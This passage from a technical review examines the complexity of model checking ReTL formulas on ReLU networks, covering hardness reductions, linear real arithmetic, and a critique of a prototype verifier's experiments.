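Here (1, 1, 1, 0) is a witness. In general, the network has 2n + m hidden neurons for n variables and m clauses, so building it takes polynomial time. A fast algorithm for Σ1 formulas would therefore give fast algorithms for 3SAT and every other problem in NP.

The reduction by Katz and co-authors used a different gadget, ReLU(ε − r) + ReLU(r + ε − 1), which was supposed to return a value between 0 and ε only for inputs close to 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, it also returns 0 at r = ½. Sälzer and Lange note that every input between 0 and 1 passes the test. Katz and co-authors repaired the gadget in a 2021 extended version of their paper, but the gap about the size of witnesses remained.

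A ReTL formula can state x[1] = 0 ∨ x[1] = 1 directly, which would make the second gadget unnecessary. Such comparisons can even express the whole 3SAT problem without referring to the network, so Σ1 checking is trivially NP-hard. The gadgets prove the stronger result that checking is NP-hard even when the specification is a single equation and the hardness comes entirely from the network.

### Interval bounds and robustness are hard too

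Sälzer and Lange also give a version of the reduction with only one output. The network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (the sum of the clause ReLUs)

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first part is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. So y reaches n/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments. In the example, n/2 is 2. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 2, whereas (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1 and (½, ½, ½, ½) gives 0.

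If the Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment, y is at most n/2 − 1 for every input in the box. Take any such input, round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, and call the rounding distances d₁, …, dₙ. The first part of y is then n/2 − (d₁ + … + dₙ). The rounded assignment violates some clause, whose three variables we can assume are different. At the original input, the ReLU for this clause is at least 1 minus the distances of those variables. Subtracting it from the first part leaves at most n/2 − 1.

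The maximum of y over the box is therefore either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1. It follows that the interval bound

∀x ∈ Rⁿ.(x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ → ○²x[1] < n/2 − ½)

is true exactly when the Boolean formula is unsatisfiable. Checking such bounds is coNP-hard, and a verifier that calculates the maximum with an error below ½ would still solve 3SAT.

The same network shows that local robustness is coNP-hard. The reduction adds a second output with the constant value n/2 − ½ and uses the ball with centre (½, …, ½) and radius ½ in the max norm. At the centre, the first output y is 0, so the network chooses class 2. The first output exceeds the second somewhere in the ball exactly when the Boolean formula is satisfiable. In the three-clause example, the second output is always 1.5 and the first approaches 2 near the corner (1, 1, 1, 0), so the network is not robust.

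### The claim of PSPACE-completeness

At the end of their complexity analysis, Liu and colleagues state that model checking for Σ1 and Π1 formulas is PSPACE-complete. They argue that the algorithm can generate the linear systems one after another, keep only the current one in memory, and stop when it finds a solution. This shows that the problem is in PSPACE, which is a weaker result than membership in NP. Completeness also requires hardness, and they give no reduction from a PSPACE-hard problem.

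Such a reduction would have dramatic consequences. If Σ1 checking were PSPACE-hard, every problem in PSPACE would reduce to a problem in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE. Hardness for Π1 formulas would lead to the same result, because PSPACE contains the complement of each of its problems. (The paper treats the two classes together. If only their union were PSPACE-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm could solve any PSPACE problem with a single question to an NP solver, which would be almost as surprising.)

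The correct classification was within reach in 2020, because it follows from Sontag's 1985 theorem once one translates the network into linear real arithmetic.

The temporal operators don't change this. Classical LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, but it deals with systems that can run forever in many different ways. A feed-forward network has only one sequence of ℓ layers, and the translation that removes X and U stays polynomial if it stores repeated parts only once.

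Only U causes such repetition. Writing out φUψ for ten positions produces 45 copies of φ, and each further level of nesting multiplies that number.

To avoid this, the translator gives a name to every combination of a subformula and a position. Let pᵢ, qᵢ and uᵢ stand for the truth of φ, ψ and φUψ at position i. Then

uᵢ ↔ qᵢ ∨ (pᵢ ∧ uᵢ₊₁)

At the last position this becomes u ↔ q. A formula with s subformulas therefore needs at most s·ℓ names for ℓ positions, each with a rule of fixed length. For 20 subformulas and ten positions, there are at most 200 rules, however deeply the until operators are nested.

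In the NP procedure, the certificate lists the truth value of every name and the activation patterns. The checker confirms that the truth values obey the rules, negates the comparisons that the certificate marks as false, and passes all the comparisons to the linear program. Naming subformulas in this way is called Tseitin's transformation. Bollig lists it among the techniques that solvers combine to decide existential linear arithmetic.

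### Small weights and simple neurons do not help

The one-output reduction shows that checking is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Sälzer and Lange show that reachability remains NP-hard even when every ReLU neuron has only one non-zero input weight. Two hidden neurons per variable, ReLU(xᵢ − ½) and ReLU(½ − xᵢ), are enough for a reduction. Their difference is xᵢ − ½ and their sum is |xᵢ − ½|. From these values, the output layer can calculate both bool(xᵢ) and the sum of the literals in each clause. The specification then requires every bool output to be 0 and every clause sum to be at least 1. The three-clause example takes eight hidden neurons.

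Restricting the weights doesn't help either. For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even if all weights and biases are −c, 0 or d. The reduction replaces the bool gadget with

d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

which is zero only at 1/c and −d/c². These two numbers now stand for true and false. With c = d = 1, the expression is 1 − |x| and the two values are 1 and −1. Limiting a network's weights to −1, 0 and 1, as people sometimes do to save memory, therefore doesn't make it easy to verify in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange can even do without the weight 0 if c = d, but then the specification has to relate different inputs to each other.

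### Few neurons or few inputs

Limiting the number of ReLU neurons does help. With k of them, there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, each requiring one linear program. If k is fixed, reachability therefore takes polynomial time, however many inputs and outputs the network has. This assumes that the specification is a conjunction of inequalities, since formulas with many "or"s are hard even without a network. Only neurons that can switch within the input region count towards k. On the unit square, only neurons 4 and 5 of the running network can switch, so k is 2.

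Limiting the number of inputs also helps, because it limits how many regions the neurons can create. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line if there are two inputs, and along a hyperplane if there are more. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so four lines cut a fifth into at most five pieces, each of which splits one region in two. Five lines give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16 regions, one more than the running network has.

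In general, n hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. For a fixed d, this grows like nᵈ/d!. With 100 hidden neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable patterns. With ten inputs, the bound is already about 19 trillion.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this count to give an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm visits every region of the input space. The network is affine in each region, so linear programs can check whether its outputs stay within a given polytope. For a fixed number of inputs and outputs and a fixed specification, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons. This is consistent with the 3SAT reduction, because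 the reduction needs one input for every Boolean variable and so doesn't keep the number of inputs fixed.

Their second result covers two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of affine functions. Any two of the affine functions are equal along a hyperplane, and the order of the functions is fixed between these hyperplanes, so a similar count applies. Every continuous piecewise affine function has a network of this form. However, Ferlez and Shoukry warn that converting a deep network into this form can require exponentially many neurons, in which case the easier check is of little use.

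These results are most useful for controllers that receive a few measurements, the application the two authors had in mind. Their method can also check whether a controlled linear system stays within a safe set after the next step. The bound is useless for networks that take images of 28 × 28 pixels, because they have 784 inputs.

In a deeper network, the sums of the second hidden layer are affine within each region of the first, so they divide each region further. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers, enumerating the regions takes time about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial. This is still polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but both numbers appear in the exponent.

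Checking would be much faster if the number of inputs, d, affected only a factor in front and not the exponent. For 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ·n² steps would need about a billion steps, whereas nᵈ is 10³⁰. Parameterised complexity theory calls a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on d. Reachability is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of ReLU neurons, k, because k contributes only the factor 2ᵏ. Problems that are hard for the class W[1], or for the larger classes W[2], W[3] and so on, are probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

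*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the number of inputs is a parameter of the second kind. It considers the simple Σ1 question of whether a network with one output produces a positive value for some input. For networks with ℓ layers after the input, this question is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d, for every ℓ ≥ 2, so it is W[1]-hard even with a single hidden layer.

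That case has a geometric meaning if the network has no biases. A zonotope is a polytope formed by adding line segments. For example, a parallelogram is the sum of two segments. The sum ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x) measures how far the zonotope formed by the segments from 0 to each aᵢ extends in the direction x. The hidden neurons with positive output weights define one zonotope in this way, and those with negative output weights define another. The output is positive for some x exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second.

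*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* also shows that the enumeration method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^o(n) for n variables. Another algorithm could be somewhat faster, but it could not remove d from the exponent.

According to the same paper, even approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard and W[ℓ−1]-hard. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is equally hard, and so is approximating it for networks with two or more hidden layers.

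## How hard is checking when quantifiers alternate?

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues covers formulas with two quantifier blocks (Σ2 and Π2), such as the one expressing surjectivity. It shows that model checking these formulas is in EXPSPACE, meaning it needs at most exponential memory in the number of hidden neurons. The bound is correct but very loose. Results on linear real arithmetic from the 1970s and 1980s give the same bound for any number of blocks, and a far lower one for two.

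Alternating quantifiers work like moves in a game. For ∀y ∃x.φ, an opponent picks y, a defender sees y and replies with x, and the defender wins if φ holds. The formula is true if the defender has a winning reply to every move. *Devil's Games and Qℝ* (2025) studies games of this kind, in which a human and a devil take turns choosing from a continuum of options.

### Where the exponential memory comes from

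The formula ∀y ∃x.(○²x = y) expresses surjectivity of the running network. ReLU elimination produces 32 linear systems, each with five sign constraints and two equations. Each equation counts as two inequalities, so each system has nine. The algorithm selects one inequality from each system and negates it, which allows 9³² selections, about 3.4 · 10³⁰. It stores only one selection of 32 inequalities at a time.

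With n hidden neurons, a selection contains 2ⁿ inequalities, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, so storing one selection takes exponential memory. The number of selections is doubly exponential in n, and so is the worst-case running time.

This calculation omits the projection step that the algorithm needs to be correct. The theorem still holds because a different algorithm, published in 1975, uses at most exponential memory.

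### Does ReTL contain Tarski arithmetic?

Liu and colleagues restrict themselves to two quantifier blocks because they expect the full logic to be prohibitively hard to check. They argue that ReTL contains Tarski arithmetic because it has quantifiers, algebraic operations and comparisons, so checking its formulas must be at least as hard as deciding Tarski arithmetic. They cite a doubly exponential complexity for deciding Tarski arithmetic.

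As we saw earlier, the premise is false, because ReTL has no products of variables and its formulas define only finite unions of polyhedra.

Even Tarski arithmetic would not have made the logic undecidable. Bollig recounts that Tarski's own algorithm was nonelementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time, and that later algorithms need doubly exponential time. But the right comparison for ReTL is linear real arithmetic. (Liu and colleagues have another reason for stopping at two blocks, which is that people find formulas with more alternations hard to understand. That reason doesn't depend on Tarski arithmetic.)

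### Deciding linear real arithmetic with finitely many test points

Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, start from the observation that a linear formula can change its truth value only at finitely many points. Take the first output of the running network at inputs (x, 0), with x between 0 and 1. It equals −156x − 26 up to x = 6/7 and −128x − 50 from there on. Write f(x) for this output and consider the sentence

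∃c ∀x.(0 ≤ x ≤ 1 → f(x) ≤ c)

The procedure begins with the inner quantifier and asks for which c some x between 0 and 1 has f(x) > c. Solving every comparison for x leaves five terms on the other side:

0, 1, 6/7, (−26 − c)/156 and (−50 − c)/128

These five points cut the line into intervals, and no comparison changes within an interval, so it is enough to test the points themselves and one point from each interval. The order of the points depends on c, so the procedure tests 17 candidates: the five points, the ten midpoints between pairs of them, a very small x and a very large x. The candidate x = 0 gives the condition c < −26, and the others add no values of c, so the bounds that work are c ≥ −26. Testing c in the same way shows that the sentence is true, for instance with c = −26.

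The method substitutes each candidate into the formula as it stands, so it doesn't need the disjunctive form that the ReTL algorithm starts from. Even so, Ferrante and Rackoff estimate that removing one quantifier can raise the formula's length to its 14th power, and removing three can raise it to the 2,744th.

To avoid this growth, their final algorithm doesn't eliminate any quantifiers. It uses the analysis only to limit the size of the test points' numerators and denominators. "For all real x" then becomes "for all fractions x within this limit", and a program can check the sentence with one nested loop per quantifier, storing only the current fraction in each loop. These fractions have at most exponentially many digits, so a sentence of length n takes memory 2^(dn) for some constant d.

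A network and a ReTL formula with its quantifiers in front translate together into a linear sentence of polynomial length. ReTL is therefore decidable in exponential space for any number of quantifier blocks. Liu and colleagues prove the same bound, but only for two blocks.

Ferrante and Rackoff also note that their procedure works equally well for the rational numbers. If a network has rational weights, a ReTL sentence therefore has the same truth value whether its variables range over the reals or the rationals. This does not extend to floating-point numbers, because there is no floating-point number between two neighbouring ones.

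### Why many alternations are expensive

No algorithm can do much better on the full theory. Fischer and Rabin (1974) prove in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that, for some constant c > 0, every decision procedure for real addition, even a nondeterministic one, needs more than 2^(cn) steps on some sentences of length n. The same lower bound holds for ReTL because its formulas need not involve the network.

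A short example shows how alternation makes this possible. Let D₀(x, y) be the formula y = x + x, and define

Dₖ₊₁(x, y) = ∃z ∀u ∀v.(((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → Dₖ(u, v))

This formula states that Dₖ leads from x to z and from z to y. Writing Dₖ out twice would double the length at every step, but the "for all" lets a single copy cover both cases. D₁ means y = 4x, D₂ means y = 16x and D₃ means y = 256x. Dₖ multiplies by 2^(2ᵏ), while its length grows only in proportion to k (apart from the names of the variables). After ten steps, the formula has 20 quantifier blocks and the factor is 2¹⁰²⁴, about 1.8 · 10³⁰⁸. Short sentences can thus force an algorithm to deal with numbers that have exponentially many digits.

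A gap remained between the lower bound on time and the upper bound on memory. *On Time-Space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (Bruss, 1978) narrowed it by showing that any decision procedure needs either memory 2^(εn) or nondeterministic time 2^(εn²) for infinitely many n, where ε is a positive constant. *The complexity of logical theories* (Berman, 1980) uses alternating Turing machines, whose steps can require either that some choice succeeds or that all choices succeed. Real addition is as hard as the hardest problems these machines can solve in exponential time while switching between the two modes only about n times. Machines with these limits can do everything a nondeterministic machine can do in exponential time, and can be simulated in exponential memory.

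### Two blocks need only polynomial memory

The hard sentences above need more quantifier blocks as they grow. With a fixed number of blocks, the problem is much easier. Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* shows that deciding linear sentences with k blocks, the first of them "there exists", is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. Applying this result to ReTL takes a short derivation.

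The translation into linear arithmetic needs a variable h for the hidden values, and that variable needs a quantifier. Let Net(x, h) be the conjunction of the neuron formulas, so that it holds exactly when h contains the hidden values for the input x. A network is a total function, so every x has exactly one such h. A statement ψ about the hidden values of x therefore has two equivalent translations:

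∃h.(Net(x, h) ∧ ψ(h))

∀h.(Net(x, h) → ψ(h))

The translator can choose the quantifier for h that matches the innermost quantifier of the formula. Surjectivity then becomes ∀y ∃x ∃h, and the common output bound becomes ∃c ∀x ∀h, so both still have two quantifier blocks. Choosing ∃h for the common output bound would give ∃c ∀x ∃h, which has three. The truth values that the translator introduces for temporal operators are also unique, so they can join the innermost block too.

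By Sontag's theorem, checking Σ2 formulas of ReTL is in Σ2ᴾ and checking Π2 formulas is in Π2ᴾ. Each problem is complete for its class because ReTL contains every linear sentence with the same quantifiers.

The problem drops to this level because, if any value of c works, one is short enough to guess, and checking that c is a Π1 question. In the common output bound on the unit square, the values of c that work start at a threshold, −24, which came from adding a few inequalities of one system. In general there may be exponentially many thresholds (or hyperplanes, for several parameters). But each one comes from multipliers that solve a small system of equations, so its coefficients have only polynomially many digits. Only a few thresholds are needed to pick out a point in the region they all bound, so some c that works is also short.

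Cucker and Koiran (1994) prove a general result of this type for a linear version of the Blum–Shub–Smale model, in which machines compute with real numbers as single units. In this linear model, quantifying over the real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over 0 and 1.

A program can therefore check a Σ2 formula by trying every short c and, for each one, every short x. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. The paper's algorithm uses exponential memory, but the problem doesn't require it. Since EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, two-block checking cannot be EXPSPACE-complete.

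| Quantifier blocks | Claim by Liu and colleagues | What follows from linear real arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| one | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete for Σ1, coNP-complete for Π1 |
| two | in EXPSPACE | complete for Σ2ᴾ and Π2ᴾ |
| k, for fixed k | none | complete for level k of the hierarchy |
| any number | at least as hard as Tarski arithmetic | in EXPSPACE, and at least exponential time |

The last column measures size by the full description of the network and the formula, including the digits of the weights.

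### Loans and explanations

The hardness of two-block checking shown so far comes from formulas that don't mention the network, but some realistic properties are just as hard to check.

Under the earlier loan requirement, every refused applicant must be able to obtain the loan through a permitted change. In this example, some features are yes/no answers u, coded as 1 and 0, that an applicant cannot change, and the others are numbers v between 0 and 1 that can change freely. The network is the one-output construction from the 3SAT reduction, which subtracts the clause ReLUs from the sum of all |xᵢ − ½|. It accepts an applicant if the score is at least n/2 − ½, where n is the number of features.

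For given answers u, some v reaches this score exactly when some true/false values for v satisfy the Boolean formula together with u. The earlier rounding argument shows this, since u already consists of zeros and ones. So the loan requirement holds exactly when every u has such true/false values for v. Deciding whether this is the case is the standard Π2ᴾ-complete problem, so checking the loan requirement is Π2ᴾ-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

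In the three-clause example with four features, the network accepts scores of 1.5 or more. If only the first feature is fixed, the requirement holds, because (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both score 2. If the last three are fixed, the requirement fails, because the applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) scores 1 and changing the first feature cannot raise that score.

Explanations of decisions lead to Σ2 formulas. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that guarantees the class when they keep their current values, whatever values the other features take. Suppose both inputs of the running network lie between 0 and 0.3, and someone asks why the origin belongs to class 1. If x₁ stays at 0, class 1 wins by at least 0.5 for every permitted x₂, so the first feature alone is a sufficient explanation. The second feature alone is not, because the input (0.03, 0) also has x₂ = 0 but gets class 2.

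Small explanations are more useful than large ones, so a natural question is whether one with at most k features exists. In ReTL, a vector s of zeros and ones can mark the chosen features:

∃s ∀x.(s marks at most k features ∧ (x agrees with the given input wherever s is 1 → x has the same class))

This question is Σ2ᴾ-hard when the features are zeros and ones. The proof starts from the problem of whether there are truth values u₁, …, uₚ for which no v makes a Boolean formula φ true. For each uᵢ, the network gets a pair of features aᵢ and bᵢ, and it also takes v as input. It returns class 1 under two conditions:

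- every pair contains at least one 1;
- some pair is (1, 1), or φ is false when a₁, …, aₚ take the place of u₁, …, uₚ.

Otherwise it returns class 2. ReLU neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not" on zeros and ones, so a network of polynomial size can do this.

The input to explain has a 1 for every feature and belongs to class 1. An explanation with at most p features must fix exactly one feature in each of the p pairs, because if neither feature in a pair were fixed, both could become 0 and the class would change. Fixing aᵢ sets uᵢ to true, and fixing bᵢ sets it to false. The class is then guaranteed exactly when no v makes φ true for the chosen values, so an explanation of size p exists if and only if such values exist.

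### Formulas that are easier than they look

The quantifier prefix gives only an upper bound on how hard a property is to check. Surjectivity has the prefix ∀∃, but for a network with one output, checking it is in NP. The output is a continuous function on a connected space, so its values form an interval, which contains every real number exactly when the output is unbounded above and below. A certificate consists of two activation patterns, one for a region where the output rises without limit and one for a region where it falls without limit. Both can be checked by linear programming.

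For example, the first output of the running network is surjective on its own. We already know that it has no upper bound. It has no lower bound either, because it equals −98t − 100 at inputs (t, 0) with t ≥ 5/3.

The shortcut through unboundedness does not work for networks with several outputs. For example, if a network's two outputs both equal its input x, each output takes every value, but the network never produces the pair (0, 1). The Π2ᴾ bound from the quantifier prefix still applies.

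Checking whether the outputs have a common upper bound also becomes easier. If P is defined by a conjunction of linear inequalities, ∃c ∀x.(x ∈ P → ○²x[1] ≤ c) is false exactly when the output rises without limit on the part of P that has some activation pattern. One such pattern is enough to prove the formula false, so the problem is in coNP even though the formula is Σ2.

Formulas about few inputs are easier for a different reason. In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe and colleagues point out that the complexity of deciding arithmetic over the reals depends mainly on the number of variables and quantifiers. For a fixed query, even one with alternating quantifiers, evaluation takes polynomial time in the length of a quantifier-free formula that defines the network's function. When the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the network has only polynomially many linear pieces,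 and listing them gives such a formula. The degree of the polynomial may still be high, and they call the algorithms "notoriously complex".

### Deciding formulas with automata

Bollig's decision procedure for linear real arithmetic uses automata instead of solving inequalities. It writes each number as a sign, binary digits, a point and infinitely many further binary digits. It places several numbers in parallel rows with their points aligned, and a Büchi automaton reads them one column at a time. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that accepts an infinite string if it can pass through a final state infinitely often while reading it.

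Some numbers have two binary encodings. For example, 6.5 is both +110.1000… and +110.0111…, just as 1 and 0.999… are the same number in decimal. The automaton for equality has to treat both encodings as equal.

The automaton for addition checks the digits column by column and tracks carries in its states. Multiplication by a constant uses doubling and addition. For the sum 6x₁ − 7x₂ − 10 in neuron 1 of the running network, the construction computes 6x₁ as 4x₁ + 2x₁ and 7x₂ as 4x₂ + 2x₂ + x₂. To multiply by a fraction m/n, it checks that n times the result equals m times the input.

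Each logical operation then corresponds to an operation on automata:

- "Or" combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either of them accepts.
- "Not" takes the complement, restricted to strings that spell numbers correctly.
- "There exists x" erases the track of x. A further step allows for leading zeros that only the erased number needed.

Once every quantifier has been processed, the automaton has no tracks left. The sentence is true if this automaton accepts anything, which an algorithm can check in time proportional to the automaton's size.

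Alternation takes a lot of computation here too. Erasing a track can make an automaton nondeterministic, and complementing a nondeterministic automaton can make it exponentially larger. Bollig cites two results showing that repeated alternation does not make the size of the final automaton grow as a tower of exponentials. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed that a restricted type of deterministic automaton is always enough, and Klaedtke proved a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

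The number of tracks is a practical problem for networks. If every input, sum, hidden value and output in the running example has its own track, there are 14 tracks and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible columns of digits. An image with 784 pixels would need 784 tracks for the input alone.

The method's one clear advantage over projecting polyhedra is that it extends easily to integers. A number is an integer if it can be written with only zeros after the point, which an automaton can check. The method can therefore decide formulas in which a feature such as the number of children must be an integer. An exercise in Bollig's notes adds a predicate for powers of two.

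### Other activation functions

These results depend on ReLU being piecewise linear. If neurons computed z² instead, formulas could multiply variables, because

x·y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

The premise about Tarski arithmetic would then be correct. Checking would still be decidable.

Nobody knows whether checking is decidable for activation functions that involve exponentials. Bollig considers networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), tanh, and a logarithmic ReLU, η(z) = ln(1 + max(0, z)). Neural Network Logic over these networks is as expressive as Tarski arithmetic extended with the exponential function. Whether that theory is decidable is an open question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

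One direction of the proof writes each activation function with exponentials. For example, y = σ(z) becomes y·(1 + e^z) = e^z.

The other direction has to recover the exponential function and multiplication from networks. Formulas can use inverse functions, because x = σ(y) means the same as y = σ⁻¹(x). The natural logarithm then comes from two equations:

ln r = η(r − 1) for r ≥ 1

ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + η(r) for 0 < r < 1

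At r = ½, the second equation gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln ½. Swapping the two variables of the logarithm gives the exponential function. Multiplication of positive numbers follows from x·y = e^(ln x + ln y), and a change of sign extends this to negative numbers.

The hyperbolic tangent is not essential here, since it can be written using the sigmoid as tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. But the proof relies on the logarithmic ReLU in both equations. For networks that use only ReLU and sigmoid neurons, the translation into exponentials still works, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make checking them decidable. The converse does not follow from the proof, so checking those networks might be decidable even if the theory with the exponential function is not.

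## What did the prototype show, and what can current verifiers check?

Liu and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a prototype and ran five experiments. They wanted to show that the approach works, especially for formulas with two quantifier blocks, which they thought earlier tools couldn't handle. Only the last experiment uses such a formula. They didn't try to compete with other verifiers.

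| Experiment | Formula | Class | Verdicts | Time per run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | ∃x ∈ R³.Mx = (25, 0, 6) | Σ1 | 6 true | 0.72–0.82 |
| Tie | ∃x ∈ R².(x[1] < 5 ∧ ○²x[1] = ○²x[2]) | Σ1 | 5 true, 1 false | 0.82–2.06 |
| Interval | ∀x ∈ R².(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] < 20) | Π1 | 4 true, 2 false | 0.92–1.33 |
| Local robustness | one class scores at least as high as the other throughout a ball | Π1 | 14 true, 4 false | 0.82–1.34 |
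| Boundedness | ∀x ∈ R².∃c ∈ R.(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] ≤ c) | Π2 | 5 true, 1 time-out | 1.02–1,547 |

The first three experiments use the six small networks from the paper's appendix. INT 1 to INT 3 have integer weights, and FLT 1 to FLT 3 have decimal weights. The robustness experiment uses only INT 1, the running example. All six networks are small enough for a reader to check the verdicts by hand.

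### Equations and ties

The feasibility formula tests whether three linear equations in three unknowns have a solution, and they do, at (−131/5, 143/5, 113/5). The formula contains no ○, so the answer doesn't depend on the network, and running it on six networks repeats the same test six times. The vector x even has three entries, while the networks accept two. The times are still a useful baseline. If solving three equations takes 0.7 seconds, then start-up probably accounts for most of the second or so that the next three experiments take.

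The tie formula does depend on the network. On INT 1, as we saw earlier, the witness is a rounded version of (−13/37, −64/37). At the exact point, neurons 1, 2 and 3 contribute nothing, neuron 4 has the value 249/37 and neuron 5 has the value 304/37. The outputs are

y₁ = 4·249/37 − 8·304/37 − 10 = −1806/37

y₂ = −249/37 − 5·304/37 − 1 = −1806/37

so both are about −48.81. At the printed decimals they differ by about 4·10⁻⁷, which suggests that the prototype calculates with floating-point numbers and accepts small errors.

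On INT 2, the witness is close to (9/92, 57/92), where both outputs are exactly −7.75. The next row of the table is also labelled "INT 2" and has the verdict "false". This must be INT 3, because no tie is possible there. If h₁, …, h₅ are its hidden values, then

y₂ − y₁ = h₁ + 7h₂ + 2h₃ + 17h₄ + 5h₅ + 9

Hidden values are never negative, so class 2 wins by at least 9 for every input.

The printed witnesses for the decimal networks are less accurate. At those for FLT 2 and FLT 3, the outputs are about 0.14 and 0.003 apart, and moving the input by roughly a millionth or less would close either gap. The witness for FLT 1 is wrong. Its coordinates are about −2.5 billion and −61 million, and with the printed weights the outputs there differ by about 4.7·10¹⁴. The verdict "true" is still correct, because class 1 wins at (0, 0) and class 2 wins at (4, 0), so the two classes tie somewhere between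 those points, near (0.632, 0).

### An easy interval bound

All six verdicts in the interval experiment are correct, but the limit of 20 makes them easy to reach. On INT 2, every weight into the first output is negative and the bias is −4, so y₁ is at most −4 on the whole plane. On INT 3, the weights are negative or zero and the bias is −8. The signs of the output weights are therefore enough to decide both cases, regardless of the first layer.

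The other networks are not close to the limit either. On the unit square, y₁ reaches at most −24 on INT 1 and about −84 on FLT 2. At the counterexamples for FLT 1 and FLT 3, y₁ is about 76,000 and 56,000, respectively. Checking INT 1 against two limits, one just above −24 and one just below, would have been a much better test, because a program with a small error in its linear algebra could fail it.

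### Robustness around three points

The robustness experiment comes closer to such a test. It checks balls around three points, with the radius ε set to 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.01 and 0.001. Around the origin, the formula is false for the four larger radii and true for 0.01 and 0.001, which agrees with the exact limit of 2/93.

The other two points, (410.731, 46.487) and (−305.796, 189.393), are random samples, and the formula is true for every radius. Both are far from any class boundary. At the first, the margin in favor of class 1 is about 2,837, and changing both coordinates by up to 1 can change it by at most 103. At the second, the margin is about 27,960. Twelve of the 18 runs therefore have obvious answers.

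The counterexample printed for ε = 0.025 is impossible, because both of its vectors, (0.02139, −0.05) and (−0.05, −0.5) after rounding, lie outside the ball. This looks like a copying error, since the −0.05 entries have the same digits as those in the row above, for ε = 0.05. The one number not in that row, 0.0213890, is right, because when x₂ is −0.025 the classes tie at x₁ = 1.925/90 ≈ 0.0213889, and the printed value is just on the side of class 2.

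### What the boundedness experiment measures

The boundedness experiment is the only one with two quantifier blocks. It uses random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of varying size. The last two columns of the table, which are not from the paper, compare the number of neuron subsets that ReLU elimination lists with the largest possible number of activation patterns, which comes from the earlier count of regions in the plane.

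| Hidden neurons | Time (s) | Memory (MB) | Subsets | Patterns that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.02 | 101.80 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.02 | 103.25 | 16 | 11 |
| 5 | 45.89 | 105.10 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 353.00 | 117.37 | 64 | 22 |
| 7 | 1,547.35 | 154.60 | 128 | 29 |
| 8 | over 3,600 | – | 256 | 37 |

The formula is true of every network, because for each x the output itself can serve as c. A program that always printed "true" would have given the same verdicts. The experiment therefore shows how much computation the method needs, but not whether the networks are bounded.

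With the quantifiers in the intended order, ∃c ∀x, the experiment would have been a real test only if the inputs had not been restricted to the unit square. Over the whole plane, a correct checker must find the formula true for the second output of INT 1 and false for the first.

Each additional neuron multiplies the running time by between 4.4 and 7.7, or about 6.2 on average. If this continued, ten neurons would take about four days and 15 would take more than a century. Memory use grows by only about half from three neurons to seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because their exponential bound describes the worst case.

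Much of the work is avoidable. With seven neurons and two inputs, at most 29 of the 128 subsets can be activation patterns, and possibly fewer inside the unit square. The systems for the other subsets have no solution for any c, and solving a linear program with two unknowns would show this almost immediately.

The number of subsets only doubles with each neuron, however, so listing them can't explain the whole increase. The likely cause is the step that combines the systems, where the algorithm selects one constraint from each system and negates it. With five neurons, 32 systems remain, each with five sign constraints after c is projected out, so there are 5³² (about 2·10²²) possible selections. No computer could try them one by one in 46 seconds, so the prototype must rule out large groups at once. The paper doesn't explain how, and it gives no link to the code.

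### What verifiers solved in 2026

The main comparison of neural network verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results and lists 13 tools.

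Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

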